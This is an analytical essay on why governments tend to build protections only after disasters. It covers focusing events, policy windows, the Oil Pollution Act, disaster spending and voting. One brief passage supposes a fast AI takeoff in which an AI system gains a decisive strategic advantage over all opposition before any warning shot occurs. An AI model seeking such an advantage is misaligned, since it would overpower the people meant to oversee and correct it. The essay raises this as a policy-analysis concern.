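# Focusing events: why defences are usually built after disasters, and what that means for a fast AI takeoff

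## What a focusing event is and what needs explaining

A focusing event is a sudden, harmful event, such as an earthquake, an oil spill or a terrorist attack, that pushes a neglected problem onto the political agenda. Political scientists use the idea to study a widely noticed pattern in which experts warn of a hazard for years and legislatures decline to pay for protection, then adopt much the same measures soon after a disaster. *The Oil Pollution Act of 1990*, an article in the journal *Natural Resources and Environment*, describes this as a lasting habit of the United States Congress. It gives three examples. The discovery of the contaminated site at Love Canal led to the Superfund law on hazardous waste, the disaster at Bhopal in India led to an American law on emergency planning and the public's right to know, and the grounding of the tanker Exxon Valdez in Alaska led to the Oil Pollution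 Act.

A list like this is weak evidence because it leaves out disasters that led to no law and laws that followed no disaster. It also combines the claim that warnings alone seldom produce protection with the claim that disasters usually do. Either could be true without the other. If only the first were true, society would be in a worse position than the familiar story suggests, because disasters would not usually produce protection either.

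### Kingdon's streams and the policy window

The political scientist John Kingdon introduced the term "focusing event" in 1984 in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (updated edition 2013). He had interviewed people who worked on American health and transport policy to learn why some issues get the government's attention while others never do. He described policymaking as three streams that run largely independently. The problem stream consists of the conditions that compete for officials' attention. In the policy stream, specialists draft and revise proposals, often for years and often with nobody in power listening. The politics stream consists of party control of government, interest groups' preferences, and the national mood as elected officials perceive it.

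A policy window is the short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and a favourable political mood coincide. Somebody has to join the three, and Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. They are advocates who already have a proposal and present it as the answer to whatever problem has just caught the government's attention. On this account, the remedy usually exists before the disaster, which supplies the attention and urgency that carry it into law. Thomas Birkland adds in a conference paper, *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), that everyone involved knows the window is brief. Advocates of change therefore rush to attach their proposals to the event, and defenders of existing policy try to slow things down until the public begins to notice what the remedies would cost.

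Windows can also open without a disaster, through what Kingdon called indicators. These are statistics or routine measurements, such as crime or unemployment rates, that show a problem growing. Kingdon thought that indicators often fail to make a problem obvious and that problems "need a little push". Focusing events differ from indicators partly in how the harm arrives. Birkland, following Kingdon, points out that flying is statistically safer than driving but produces more focusing events, because an air crash causes many deaths in one place on one day. Road deaths are scattered, so no minister is forced to respond to any one day's deaths.

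The boundary between indicators and focusing events is not sharp. In *During Disaster*, DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) note that the 2009 swine influenza pandemic and the 2014 Ebola epidemic escalated within months, so their case counts, which are indicators, affected governments much as a sudden event would. They argue that COVID-19, despite its effect on legislatures and newspapers, did not fit the classic definition of a focusing event because experts had expected a pandemic, it unfolded over a long period, and it had no particular location. An enormous hazard can therefore take a form that this theory does not cover well.

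### Birkland's definition

Kingdon used "focusing event" loosely, to mean a crisis or disaster, a powerful symbol that catches on, or a policymaker's personal experience. In *After Disaster* (1997), a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, Birkland limited the term to disasters and gave researchers a five-part definition they could apply to cases.

First, a focusing event must be sudden. Suddenness produces what the economist Anthony Downs called "alarmed discovery", a phase of high concern before people have worked out what a solution would require. Second, the event must be relatively rare. Birkland suspects that events which become frequent may stop focusing attention at all. Third, it must do harm or reveal the possibility of future harm, so an accident without casualties can qualify. Fourth, the actual or possible harm must fall on a definable place or on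 a community of interest, such as the people who work in one industry. Fifth, policymakers and the public must learn of the event at virtually the same time, which leaves officials little chance to settle the matter quietly first.

Birkland calls an event with these features a *potential* focusing event because nobody can tell on the day how much attention it will attract or what will come of it. It counts as a focusing event only if it then raises its issue on the political agenda. He calls his theory "entirely retrodictive" because researchers have to watch the agenda afterwards. In his own work, he looked at the following two years.

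The distinction also keeps the theory from being circular. If researchers applied the label only to disasters that changed the agenda, the claim that focusing events change agendas would be true by definition. A fair test starts with all the events that have the five features and counts how many changed the agenda, as Birkland did when he counted congressional attention after disasters. Birkland concedes that some bias remains even then, because scholars tend to study fields where disasters are common, which may amount to choosing cases by their outcome.

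### The Exxon Valdez and the Oil Pollution Act

On 24 March 1989 the Exxon Valdez ran aground in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled almost 11 million gallons of crude oil. *30 Years Ago*, a timeline by the American ocean and atmosphere agency NOAA, records that Representative Walter Jones had already introduced a bill on oil pollution eight days earlier, on 16 March.

Earlier versions of the bill dated back to 1975. Jones (1989) set out their history in *Oil Spill Compensation and Liability Legislation* while the bill was still pending, writing as a frustrated sponsor rather than a neutral historian. His committee had approved some version in every Congress for fourteen years, and the full House had passed a version in five of those Congresses. All the versions would have made spillers liable for damage and set up an industry-financed fund to pay for clean-up and compensate victims.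 The main obstacle was disagreement over whether the federal law should override the states' own liability laws and clean-up funds. In 1980, alarm over toxic waste also drew attention away from oil, and the hazardous-waste law even took the oil bill's nickname, "Superfund". The Reagan administration opposed the bill from 1981 until it changed its mind in 1984.

Disasters kept happening during those years. The Argo Merchant grounded off Nantucket in December 1976 and leaked an estimated 8.5 million gallons. The House passed a bill 322 to 59 the following September, but it died because the House and Senate could not agree. The Amoco Cadiz lost 68 million gallons off Brittany in 1978. The Ixtoc I well in the Bay of Campeche began leaking in 1979 and released at least 125 million gallons, then the largest spill in history. The last two spills each released far more oil than the Exxon Valdez,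 but neither led to a comprehensive US law.

The spill's size, then, does not explain why the deadlock broke in 1990. Birkland emphasises the pictures of oiled animals and a wilderness coast that Americans saw on television, which shocked people more than a spill in an industrial harbour would have. Repetition probably mattered too. Three more spills occurred within about a day of one another in June 1989, in Rhode Island, the Delaware River and Texas. Moorman and Stone, in *Introducing the Oil Pollution Act of 1990*, credit the eventual unanimous vote to public concern about these spills as well as the Alaskan one. Jones noticed that the debate changed from "Oil spills can happen" to "Look at what happened in Alaska".

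Even so, the law took nearly seventeen months. Both chambers had passed versions by November 1989. By then the House had also voted to let states keep stricter laws, settling a dispute that the Los Angeles Times' *House Votes to Let States Enact Strict Oil Spill Laws* reported had long blocked legislation there. The bill then sat in a conference committee. In June 1990 *WATCHING WASHINGTON FRESH SPILLS MAY PROD LAWMAKERS* (Crow 1990), a column in an oil-industry journal, reported that little had happened since the conference began and suggested that new tanker accidents off New York and Galveston might get it moving. The Senate passed the final bill 99–0 and the House passed it 360–0, and President Bush signed the Oil Pollution Act on 18 August 1990.

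The case fits Kingdon's account closely. Liability and compensation, the core of the 1975 proposal, remained the first purpose stated in the U.S. Congress' *Oil Pollution Act of 1990* (1990). The spill also led House leaders to add spill response and prevention to a bill about who pays, and the finished Act required new tankers to have double hulls, which put a second layer between the cargo and the sea. It is impossible to know whether some oil-spill law would have passed in the early 1990s anyway, but the administration's opposition had ended and Congress had already approved a tax to finance the fund. It seems safer to credit the spill with the law's timing and breadth than with its existence.

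### Attention, law, money and safety

People who say that a disaster "led to action" may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the next.

Attention is the easiest effect to produce and to measure, through news stories, hearings and speeches, but it need not lead to action. School shootings in the United States regularly dominate the agenda, yet DeLeo and colleagues observe that they seldom change policy, partly because rival groups put forward many competing accounts of the cause.

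A new law is a stronger outcome, though DeLeo and colleagues warn that it doesn't prove anyone has learned anything. Many laws passed after disasters just give existing agencies more money, without any review of whether the old policy worked. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) also distinguishes the adoption of a policy from its implementation, where results often fall short of the written policy.

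Congress can pass a law without fully funding it, or approve funding before passing the law needed to collect it. After the spills of the late 1960s, Congress created a federal clean-up fund with an authorised size of $35 million. Jones reports that it never held more than about $24 million and was down to $7.3 million in June 1989, when Exxon had already spent over $200 million on the Alaskan clean-up. In 1986 Congress approved a tax of 1.3 cents a barrel for a new fund but barred its collection until a further law set the fund's rules. Spending also differs in its purpose. Hardening means spending or rules that make a system less likely to fail, or less damaged when it does, such as double hulls. Preparedness spending reduces the harm of a future disaster, as spill-response plans do, while relief spending goes to victims and repair after one. The oil bills of 1975 to 1988 were mostly about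 relief.

The hardest thing to establish is whether the system became safer. Spills in American waters fell between 1991 and 1995, and tank vessels caused none above a million gallons. But the National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998) concluded that the double-hull section of the Act could not have caused the fall, because the first compulsory retirements of single-hull ships came only in 1995 and the last safety rules for the remaining ones in January 1997. Its committee credited better inspections and owners' fear of the cost of a spill, which the Act's liability provisions had raised. It also found that new double-hull ships with a single cargo tank across the full width, which the design rules of the time allowed, would on average release about twice as much oil in an accident as ships with divided tanks.

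Homan and Steiner (2008), in *OPA 90's impact at reducing oil spills*, used a longer run of data, from 1976 to 2004. Spills had already been declining for years before the Act, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate its effect. They modelled the yearly number of spills, controlling for factors such as oil traffic, the number of tankers and the price of oil, and found that both the new liability regime and the share of double-hulled tankers were associated with statistically significant reductions. This is decent evidence that the Act worked, but their liability variable only marks the years from 1991 onwards, so it would also pick up anything else that changed at about that time.

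The delays in this case show why the date of a law is a poor measure of protection. The response lag is the time from an event to the date on which a protective measure is in force, and one disaster can have several such lags. Environment Hawai'i's *Congress Gets Tough On Spillers* used the Act's deadlines to predict that the first ship would sail under an approved spill plan in about August 1993, more than four years after the Exxon Valdez. *A Final Farewell to Single-Hull Oil Tankers* (Helton, 2014) gives the final deadline for single-hull tankers as 1 January 2015, a lag of almost twenty-six years. A society can tolerate such a lag with oil spills because it can survive each one, and the next is much like the last.

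### When the first disaster might be the last

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, because of luck or a last safeguard. In principle, people can learn from a near miss without suffering that harm, but they can interpret it in opposite ways. In 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down and, by all accounts, killed no one. Birkland found that supporters of nuclear power presented the accident to Congress as a success, arguing that the plant's layered safeguards had held.

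In debates about AI, a warning shot is a survivable event that persuades people of a much larger danger and leaves them enough time to act, meaning longer than the response lag. The Exxon Valdez spill would not count, since the law that followed it was aimed at more spills of the same kind. The alternative to waiting for a warning shot is anticipatory policy, which means taking protective action based on forecasts or indicators before the disaster happens.

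A fast takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman AI in a time too short for ordinary institutions to respond. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in capability large enough for its holder, whether a state, a company or an AI system, to overcome all opposition. If societies mostly build their defences after a disaster, they depend on surviving the first one and having time to respond before the next. If a fast takeoff gave an AI system or its owner a decisive strategic advantage before any smaller disaster had occurred, no policy window would open afterwards, and the only defences would be those people had already built in response to warnings.

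## Theory: why protection waits for a disaster

Whether warnings alone could lead people to build defences depends on why they usually don't. One explanation is that a legislature can attend to only a few problems at a time and neglects the rest until something forces one of them forward. Another is that politicians expect voters to give them no credit for prevention, or even to punish them for it. A third is that people who have lived through many quiet years reasonably conclude that the danger is small. These could all be true at once, but they call for different remedies. For example, a better warning might correct a mistaken belief, but it would do little to sway a politician who already accepts the warning and fears the voters.

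### Limited attention

*The Politics of Attention* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2005) observes that governments have too much information rather than too little. Agencies, lobbyists, academics and think tanks all press their findings on American policymakers, whose hardest task is deciding which problems to work on. On this view, policymakers usually received the warnings they ignored, but spent their time on other problems.

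Governments cope by dividing up the work. *Punctuated Equilibrium* (Cairney, 2011) describes how small groups of officials and specialists handle most subjects side by side, which political scientists call parallel processing. Presidents, ministers and full legislatures can take up only a few issues, roughly one at a time. Groups that like the existing policy therefore have good reason to keep it away from them. They may present the problem as already solved, or as too technical for outsiders. If this works, they hold what Baumgartner and Jones call a policy monopoly. Their opponents try to break the monopoly by changing how people see the issue and by taking the issue to a friendlier court, committee or level of government.

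The result is punctuated equilibrium, a pattern in which policy barely changes for long periods and then changes a lot in a short time. Suppose a hazard grows by one unit a year and a legislature acts only when its rules are ten units behind. The rules will stay the same for nine years and then change by ten units in the tenth. A disaster can trigger the change sooner by showing how far behind the rules are. Jones and Baumgartner add that political institutions make the jumps larger, because several bodies must agree to a law, sometimes by more than a simple majority.

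Jones and Baumgartner also warn against assuming that a signal must cross a fixed threshold before governments act. A signal that would produce action when the agenda is nearly empty may produce none when it is crowded, as American oil-spill reformers found in 1980, when Congress was occupied with toxic waste. Governments can also overreact to weak signals. Their example is the Bush administration's attack on Iraq over claims about weapons of mass destruction.

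Jones and Baumgartner (2005) argue that if governments adjusted policy in proportion to incoming information, the sizes of policy changes would follow a bell curve, in which very large changes almost never happen. If governments respond disproportionately, as the theory holds, the distribution should instead have a tall peak and fat tails, meaning a great many tiny changes and far more huge ones than a bell curve allows. Baumgartner, Mortensen and colleagues (2009) found this pattern in several decades of government activity in the United States, Belgium and Denmark. *How Robust are Distributional Findings of Punctuated Equilibrium in Public* (2014) reports that the fat tails are highly robust.

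This is good evidence that policy moves in jumps, but much weaker evidence about the role of disasters. The data cover policy changes of every kind, and a jump can follow an election or a successful campaign. The shape of the distribution also doesn't show how much of the pattern comes from limited attention. *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, a manuscript that includes a chapter by True, Jones and Baumgartner, attributes most of the pattern in government outputs to institutional friction, the difficulty of getting a decision through. The oil-spill bills fit that explanation, since they kept failing despite a House committee's steady attention.

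In the United States, nuclear power policy changed sharply before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, which many people believe caused the industry's collapse. Birkland cites Baumgartner and Jones's finding that the closed group that ran nuclear policy, the Atomic Energy Commission and a single joint committee of Congress, had broken up by 1974. Several committees and a more sceptical regulator replaced it, and Baumgartner and Jones considered civilian nuclear power "for all practical purposes, dead" five years before the accident. Anyone who looked only at what came after the accident would credit it with a change that was already largely complete.

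### The issue-attention cycle

Limited attention also implies that interest in any one problem will not last. Downs (1972) argued in *Up and down with ecology* that most of America's important domestic problems go through an "issue-attention cycle", in which a problem suddenly becomes prominent, stays so briefly and then fades from public attention while still largely unresolved.

The cycle has five stages. In the first, experts know about the problem but the public does not. In the second, a crisis makes the public aware of the problem and alarmed by it, and brings what Downs called euphoric enthusiasm. In the third, people realise what real progress would cost. In the fourth, public interest gradually declines. In the fifth, the problem enters what Downs, as Cahn quotes him, called "a twilight realm of lesser attention or spasmodic recurrences of interest".

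*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) points out that Downs left the timing of his third stage, when people discover the costs, unclear. If they discover the costs before the government acts, their enthusiasm may fade before anything is built. If they discover them afterwards, there is already an agency with a budget, a staff and clients who will defend it, and it will not disappear just because the public has lost interest. Protection is therefore more likely to outlast a disaster if the government acts before people discover the costs.

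To test the cycle, Peters and Hogwood collected 2,071 changes in the organisation of the US federal government between 1933 and 1982, counting each time an agency or office was created, replaced or abolished. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. The busiest decade accounted for 67% of activity on the environment, then a new field, but only 29% on natural resources. Activity usually stayed above its starting level after the peak. In areas that peaked in the middle of the period, where a before-and-after comparison was possible, it was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before.

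Policy areas varied around that average. Defence, international affairs, welfare, education and transport all became more active, but housing, which also peaked in the 1940s, was about as active afterwards as it had been in the 1930s. Agency reorganisation is also a rough measure of protection, and many of the peaks came from the New Deal and the Second World War rather than from accidents or natural disasters. Still, the study is some evidence that a burst of attention can leave lasting institutions. Downs himself expected problems that had been through the cycle to receive more attention, on average, than those the public had yet to discover.

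### What politicians expect from voters

A legislature could have plenty of time to deal with a hazard and still not act, because its members want to be re-elected. When prevention works, voters cannot easily tell whether it stopped a disaster or none was coming. Relief is much easier to see, and American election data suggest that voters reward it but not preparedness.

Governments can underspend on prevention even when voters are neither foolish nor short-sighted. Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, show this with a formal model of elections in which prevention has an up-front cost and brings benefits over time, and in which politicians know their own motives but voters do not. In the model, fully rational voters are certain that incumbents spend less on prevention than would be good for voters, yet they re-elect those incumbents at very high rates and would punish one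 who spent more.

Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 100 politicians profit privately from prevention contracts and always spend heavily and wastefully. The other 80 are honest and spend heavily only when they see evidence of real danger, as 8 of them do. Voters cannot see that evidence. They see 28 heavy spenders, of whom 20, or 71%, profit privately. A challenger picked at random has only a 20% chance of being that type, so replacing a heavy spender makes sense. Honest politicians foresee this and hold back even when the danger is real, which makes heavy spending an even stronger sign of self-interest. Even voters who understand this may keep an honest underspender, because low spending is the best sign of honesty they have.

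If suspicion is the obstacle, a disaster removes it for a while, because everyone has seen the danger and an honest politician can spend on protection without looking corrupt. By the same reasoning, we would expect politicians to act earlier where voters can check the need for themselves. After a disaster, we would expect politicians to favour protection against the hazard voters have just seen over equally useful protection against one they haven't. People who bear their own losses and face no election, such as the owner of a factory on a flood plain, should have less reason to wait.

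Survey evidence complicates the electoral explanation. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* reports strong support both for prevention policies and for candidates who pursue them, even among the groups most opposed. This support held when the researchers changed the wording, presented counterarguments and asked people to accept trade-offs. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), an account of the research, adds that respondents would put 48% towards preparedness, far more than the United States now spends.

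These results count against the idea that voters don't care about prevention. They are weaker evidence against Gailmard and Patty's model, in which voters want more prevention but can't be sure why a politician is offering it, because a survey question about a candidate who supports prevention leaves out most of that doubt. Still, officials who assume that any spending on prevention will lose them votes may be too pessimistic, and that assumption could delay protection.

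### Learning from quiet years

Waiting for a disaster can also be what a careful and unbiased person would do. Imagine a planner who does not know how often severe floods strike her town. She assumes that they arrive at random, at a constant average rate per year, and she describes her uncertainty about that rate with a gamma distribution, which statisticians often use for unknown rates because it is easy to update. Her starting estimate, or prior mean, is one flood in 50 years. She gives it only as much weight as a 50-year record containing a single flood. After *t* years in which *k* floods have occurred, her estimate of the yearly rate is

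(1 + *k*) / (50 + *t*).

A flood barrier costs the town 1 unit a year and prevents a loss of 60 units whenever a flood comes. The expected saving each year is 60 times the estimated number of floods per year, so the barrier is worth paying for when that estimate is above 1/60, or one flood every 60 years.

| Years elapsed | Floods so far | Estimated yearly rate | Expected saving per year | Is the barrier worth 1 a year? |
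|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/50 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 10 | 0 | 1/60 | 1.00 | Break-even |
| 25 | 0 | 1/75 | 0.80 | No |
| 26 | 1 | 2/76 | 1.58 | Yes |
| 70 | 1 | 2/120 | 1.00 | Break-even |

The planner pays for the barrier at first. Each quiet year slightly lowers her estimate of the flood risk, and after ten she stops paying. A flood in year 26 nearly doubles the estimate, so she starts paying again and continues for 44 more quiet years. No one with the same prior and information could have done better on average, even though to an outsider this looks like a society that let its defences lapse, suffered for it and then rushed to rebuild.

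Her situation is also likely, since her starting beliefs imply a 50/60, or five in six, chance of no flood in the first ten years. An unbiased planner in her position will therefore usually have given up the barrier before the first flood. The arithmetic also fits Birkland's suspicion that frequent events stop focusing attention. The first flood roughly doubles her estimate, but the second raises it by only about a half and the third by about a third.

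The example assumes that the loss is bounded and not very large compared with the cost of protection. If a flood cost 600 instead of 60, the planner would keep the barrier through 550 quiet years, so the planner's beliefs alone can't justify neglecting a cheap defence against an enormous loss. The example also assumes that the town survives the flood, since an estimate that improves in year 26 is useless if nobody is left to act on it.

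The flood must also change the planner's estimate substantially. If she had started with the same estimate but with the confidence that 500 years of records and ten floods would give her, she would have kept the barrier for the first 100 quiet years, and a flood in year 26 would have raised her estimate by only about a tenth. She must also be able to start and stop protection quickly, which is not possible with double-hulled tankers. If the hazard is growing, a quiet past is a poor guide to next year. Even where all these conditions hold, experiments suggest that people often judge rare risks less well than this planner does.

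The belief and attention explanations differ on which disasters should matter. If people respond because they update their estimates of risk, they should respond most to events that surprise experts, and nearly as much to a disaster abroad as to one at home when the hazard is the same. The reaction to the Exxon Valdez spill fits this poorly, because after the larger spills of 1978 and 1979, another grounding could hardly have changed an informed estimate of how often such accidents happen. The reaction makes more sense if people have limited attention and the television pictures drew it to the spill.

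The explanations also differ on how protection ends. The planner abandons her defences decades after the flood, once a long quiet period has lowered her estimate of the risk. In Downs's cycle, support weakens as soon as people realise what protection costs, even though the danger has not changed. A government that cuts a programme two years after a disaster has probably not learned that the hazard is rarer than it thought.

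### Disagreement about what an event means

The planner could easily recognise a flood, but political events are harder to count. This is the main point of Birkland's revision of his own theory, which he presented in 2019 as work in progress. In his earlier, fairly mechanical account, an event revealed information about causes, which narrowed the debate, and policymakers then learned what had gone wrong and tried to fix it. He now calls that account "at best incomplete".

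Birkland points out that more information does not always make an event less ambiguous, and that in fields where disasters are common, specialists may learn little from a new one. Large events also become symbols. People can usually agree on when and where a disaster happened, but each group can give it the meaning that best serves its own goals. Birkland therefore expects the range of proposals to widen after an event, then narrow as people drop ideas that are unpopular, unconstitutional or too expensive. He concludes that a focusing event can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but doesn't guarantee learning or policy change.

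The response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 shows how a government can act before it learns from a disaster. Congress passed the USA Patriot Act within weeks, and Birkland says that many, if not most, of its provisions had been on the political right's wish list for years. The government set up the official commission more than a year after the attacks. The Department of Homeland Security was already open when the commission published its final report in 2004.

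After the 1999 Columbine school shooting, Americans blamed guns, violent entertainment, careless parents and a lack of money for prevention programmes. Congress settled on tougher penalties and more funding for school security. Birkland argues that these were among the few things it could do. The constitution protects films and games, local authorities run most schools, and the gun lobby could block gun control. In this case, the limits on Congress's power explain its response better than any lesson from the shooting.

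Birkland takes these cases from his own earlier research, so they illustrate the revised theory but don't independently test it. They also expose a weakness in the belief explanation, because two groups can update correctly on the same event and disagree more afterwards. Suppose that both groups start with the planner's prior and see an accident like Three Mile Island in year 26, after 25 years without one. Critics of nuclear power count it as a disaster, so their estimate rises to 2/76 and they want more protection. Supporters count it as a success for the safety systems, so their estimate falls to 1/76 and they think the existing protection costs more than it is worth.

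The 2026 article *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* argues that disasters have recently lost some of their power to focus attention. It attributes this to the flood of information, misinformation and partisan conflict during COVID-19, which it says made the public less responsive both to focusing events and to the stories advocates tell about them. The study used Google search data to track public interest in 18 hurricanes for a year each, six from before the pandemic, six from during it and six from after. Interest was significantly lower in the later two groups.

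Interest in hurricanes stayed low after the pandemic, which gives the argument some support, because interest should have recovered if the pandemic had only crowded hurricanes off the agenda. But the comparison covers only six storms in each period, and they may have differed in strength and in how many people they threatened. People may also have started looking for storm news somewhere other than Google, and frequent hurricanes could have dulled interest even without conflicting stories. Brookings describes a related effect of social media, which speeds up attention cycles, shortens attention spans and lets misinformation distort how people define a problem. If that is right, advocates may now have less time to turn a disaster into law, although search counts don't measure whether legislatures have become less likely to act.

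## Statistics on legislatures, elections and insurance

Legislatures keep records of what they discuss, so researchers can count how often members raised a hazard before and after a disaster. They can also compare disasters with election results and insurance sales. Unlike a list of famous laws, these statistics include disasters that changed nothing. They suggest that after a disaster, Congress usually talks more about the hazard and pays for relief. But in the most detailed American spending data, counties that suffered more damage did not get significantly more money for preparedness.

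### Congress after four kinds of disaster

In *After Disaster*, Birkland compared four kinds of disaster to find out why some events attract more attention than others. His later lecture slides (Birkland 2005, *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards*) set out the model he tested. He expected attention to depend on news coverage, deaths and damage, how widely the harm spread, how many groups spoke up about the event, and the tone of what they said about existing policy. The model fitted earthquakes better than hurricanes, and tone mattered more for earthquakes.

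Birkland (1998) reports in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* that most of these events changed which issues dominated the agenda in their field. Some also led interest groups to mobilise, either to widen the debate or to contain it, as supporters of nuclear power did after Three Mile Island. The effect varied considerably with the kind of event and with which groups were already organised.

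Birkland calls natural disaster policy a "policy without publics", because no mass movement campaigns for it and technical experts have to press for it instead. Such experts pressed for earthquake policy but mostly not for hurricane policy. Seismologists founded a professional society in 1906, engineers later founded an institute for earthquake research, and by the 1970s they had allies in Senator Cranston and in Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser. Congress created a national programme to reduce earthquake losses in 1977, but did not create one for wind hazards until 2004.

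The history of California shows how advocates affect whether a disaster leads to new laws. After the San Francisco earthquake of 1906, local boosters denied the danger, and Birkland lists no law resulting from it. The far less deadly Long Beach earthquake of 1933 led to the Field Act, which required safer school buildings. Birkland traces five measures to the San Fernando earthquake of 1971, including rules on hospitals and on building near faults. He also attributes two California laws of 1986 to an earthquake in Mexico City the year before. This fits the idea that people learn from disasters, since an earthquake abroad is informative if the buildings and the ground are similar. It also fits the idea that Californian engineers had proposals ready and used whatever event came along.

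The only hurricane Birkland could find with a comparable influence on state policy was Andrew, which struck Florida in 1992. Florida changed its building code and enforcement, set up a catastrophe fund and in 1999 began spending $10 million a year on reducing hurricane losses.

He also compared what witnesses told Congress. Earthquake witnesses talked mainly about disaster relief when the hearing concerned a particular earthquake, and about the national programme for reducing losses when it didn't. Hurricane witnesses talked mainly about relief in both kinds of hearing. So most of the discussion of hardening took place between disasters, among specialists who would have been there anyway. A researcher who only counted hearings would miss this and treat a burst of testimony about relief as a step towards safety.

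It is hard to tell how much of the difference between the two fields is due to advocates. Birkland lists other reasons for the slower progress on hurricanes. Hurricanes come with warnings, so people can evacuate, and they strike scattered places. Protection against them relies on unpopular restrictions on where people build, while protection against earthquakes relies more on engineering. Data from only two fields are not enough to separate these explanations, but the contrast between 1906 and 1933 within one state suggests that organised expertise mattered.

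### Disease outbreaks and the COVID-19 pandemic

DeLeo and colleagues asked a similar question about infectious disease. For each of the 103 quarters from the start of 1995 through the third quarter of 2020, they counted the *Congressional Record* entries and *New York Times* stories that mentioned COVID-19, SARS, avian influenza, swine influenza or Ebola. They related these counts to the number of human cases worldwide.

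They used negative binomial regression, which suits counts that are usually small but sometimes very large. The standard version models the logarithm of the expected count, so if the coefficient for an outbreak is *b*, an increase of one standard deviation in its cases multiplies the expected count by *e* to the power *b*. The table shows four of their results converted this way.

| Outbreak | One standard deviation in cases | Congressional entries multiplied by | News stories multiplied by |
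|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 1,729,032 | 2.0 | 30 |
| SARS | 685 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Avian influenza | 8 | 1.4 | 1.2 (not significant) |
| Ebola, 2014 | 1,526 | 1.1 (not significant) | 1.5 |

DeLeo and colleagues report that COVID-19 produced increases of almost 70% in Congress and more than 300% in the newspaper. They appear to have read the coefficients, 0.706 and 3.394, directly as percentages, which is roughly right for small coefficients but gives much too low a figure for large ones. Exponentiating the coefficients, as is usual, gives a doubling in Congress and a thirtyfold rise in the newspaper. Neither pair of figures should be treated as precise, because only three of the 103 quarters fell during the pandemic. It is safe to conclude only that COVID-19 took over both agendas, which was already clear.

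Avian influenza never infected more than 120 people in a year, yet a rise of eight cases was associated with about a third more entries in the *Congressional Record*. Swine influenza made hundreds of thousands of people ill but had no significant effect in either model. Congress cannot have been responding only to the harm done so far. Avian influenza killed few people but might have become a pandemic, and it developed slowly enough for legislators to revise the arrangements for health emergencies and the liability rules for vaccines. Indicators can therefore prompt a legislature to act without a disaster, at least when it is already familiar with the kind of event it fears.

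COVID-19 did not fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event because it was drawn out and global, and because officials knew about it before the public did. Chinese authorities reported a cluster of infections on 31 December 2019. The *New York Times* first wrote about it on 6 January, and the CDC activated its emergency management structure the next day, but widespread news coverage began only in February and March. The US government therefore had several weeks to act, or to play down the danger, before most voters were paying attention.

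Once Congress acted, it moved fast. A bill with $8.3 billion for the health response became law on 6 March 2020, two days after its introduction, and the $2 trillion CARES Act followed on 27 March. DeLeo and colleagues counted eleven laws by the autumn. Nearly all paid for relief, testing and care or loosened the rules of existing programmes, and none tried to prevent another pandemic. The researchers suggest that a long crisis opens several policy windows, but that legislators use them for urgent relief and learning has to wait until the crisis is over. Congress was also meeting remotely and in small groups, which made it harder for members to exchange ideas. The study ended during the pandemic, so it can't show whether the learning came later.

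### One event or several

DeLeo and colleagues conclude from O'Donovan's 2017 research that single events seldom open a policy window. O'Donovan found that windows open as experience with a problem accumulates over several events. The experience of neighbouring places may also matter during the short time a window is open.

The oil spills of 1989 fit this finding, since three more followed within months of the Exxon Valdez. The finding fits less well with the careful planner of the previous section. If legislatures learned as she does, the first disaster should persuade them most. Friction may be a better explanation. Each event wears down some of the opposition or gives advocates more practice, and the law passes once these effects have built up enough.

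Repeated events would produce some of this pattern even if legislatures learned nothing from one to the next. Suppose every disaster has a 20% chance of leading to a law, whatever happened before it. Then 20% of places will have a law after one disaster, and 67% will after five. To show that experience accumulates, researchers have to find that the fifth disaster is more likely to produce a law than the first. If it is, one survivable accident will often not be enough to change policy, however clear its lesson looks to specialists.

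### How voters treat relief and preparedness

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) provides the best-known evidence that voters discourage prevention. It combines county results from the five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with estimates of natural disaster damage and records of federal spending on relief and preparedness. Relief spending was mostly direct payments, for example to farmers who had lost crops. Preparedness spending included flood control, beach protection, earthquake planning and firefighter training.

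For each election, they tested whether the president's party did better in counties that had received more of either kind of money over the previous three years. They compared each county with its own results in other elections and removed nationwide swings, so lasting traits, such as always voting Republican or being prone to flooding, cannot explain the result by themselves. They also controlled for disaster damage and the party's previous vote in the county.

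Voters rewarded spending on disaster relief. An increase from $1 to $10 per person in a county was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the president's party, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative and not distinguishable from zero. Even at the top of the 95% confidence interval, the same increase in preparedness spending would have gained the party only about 0.1 points.

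Healy and Malhotra then looked for the reason. Voters did not reward preparedness projects that began and ended within one term, which suggests that they weren't just crediting the wrong president. Nor did they reward the largest projects, which should have been easier to notice. Relief paid in the final year before an election produced the same gain as relief spread over three years, so voters weren't just responding to the most recent payments.

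Relief payments to individuals won votes, but collective relief, such as grants to clear debris, had no detectable effect. Voters may therefore be rewarding money that reaches them personally, rather than favouring relief over prevention. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, so the data can't show whether voters would reward a government that paid to strengthen their houses.

In the late 1990s a federal programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and leaders in preparing for disasters. Between the 1996 and 2000 elections, the change in the Democratic vote was 1.9% more favourable in those counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra treat this as only suggestive, because the chosen communities may have differed in other ways. If the effect is real, preparedness can win votes when people see it happening.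 That would help to reconcile the election results with surveys in which voters say they value prevention.

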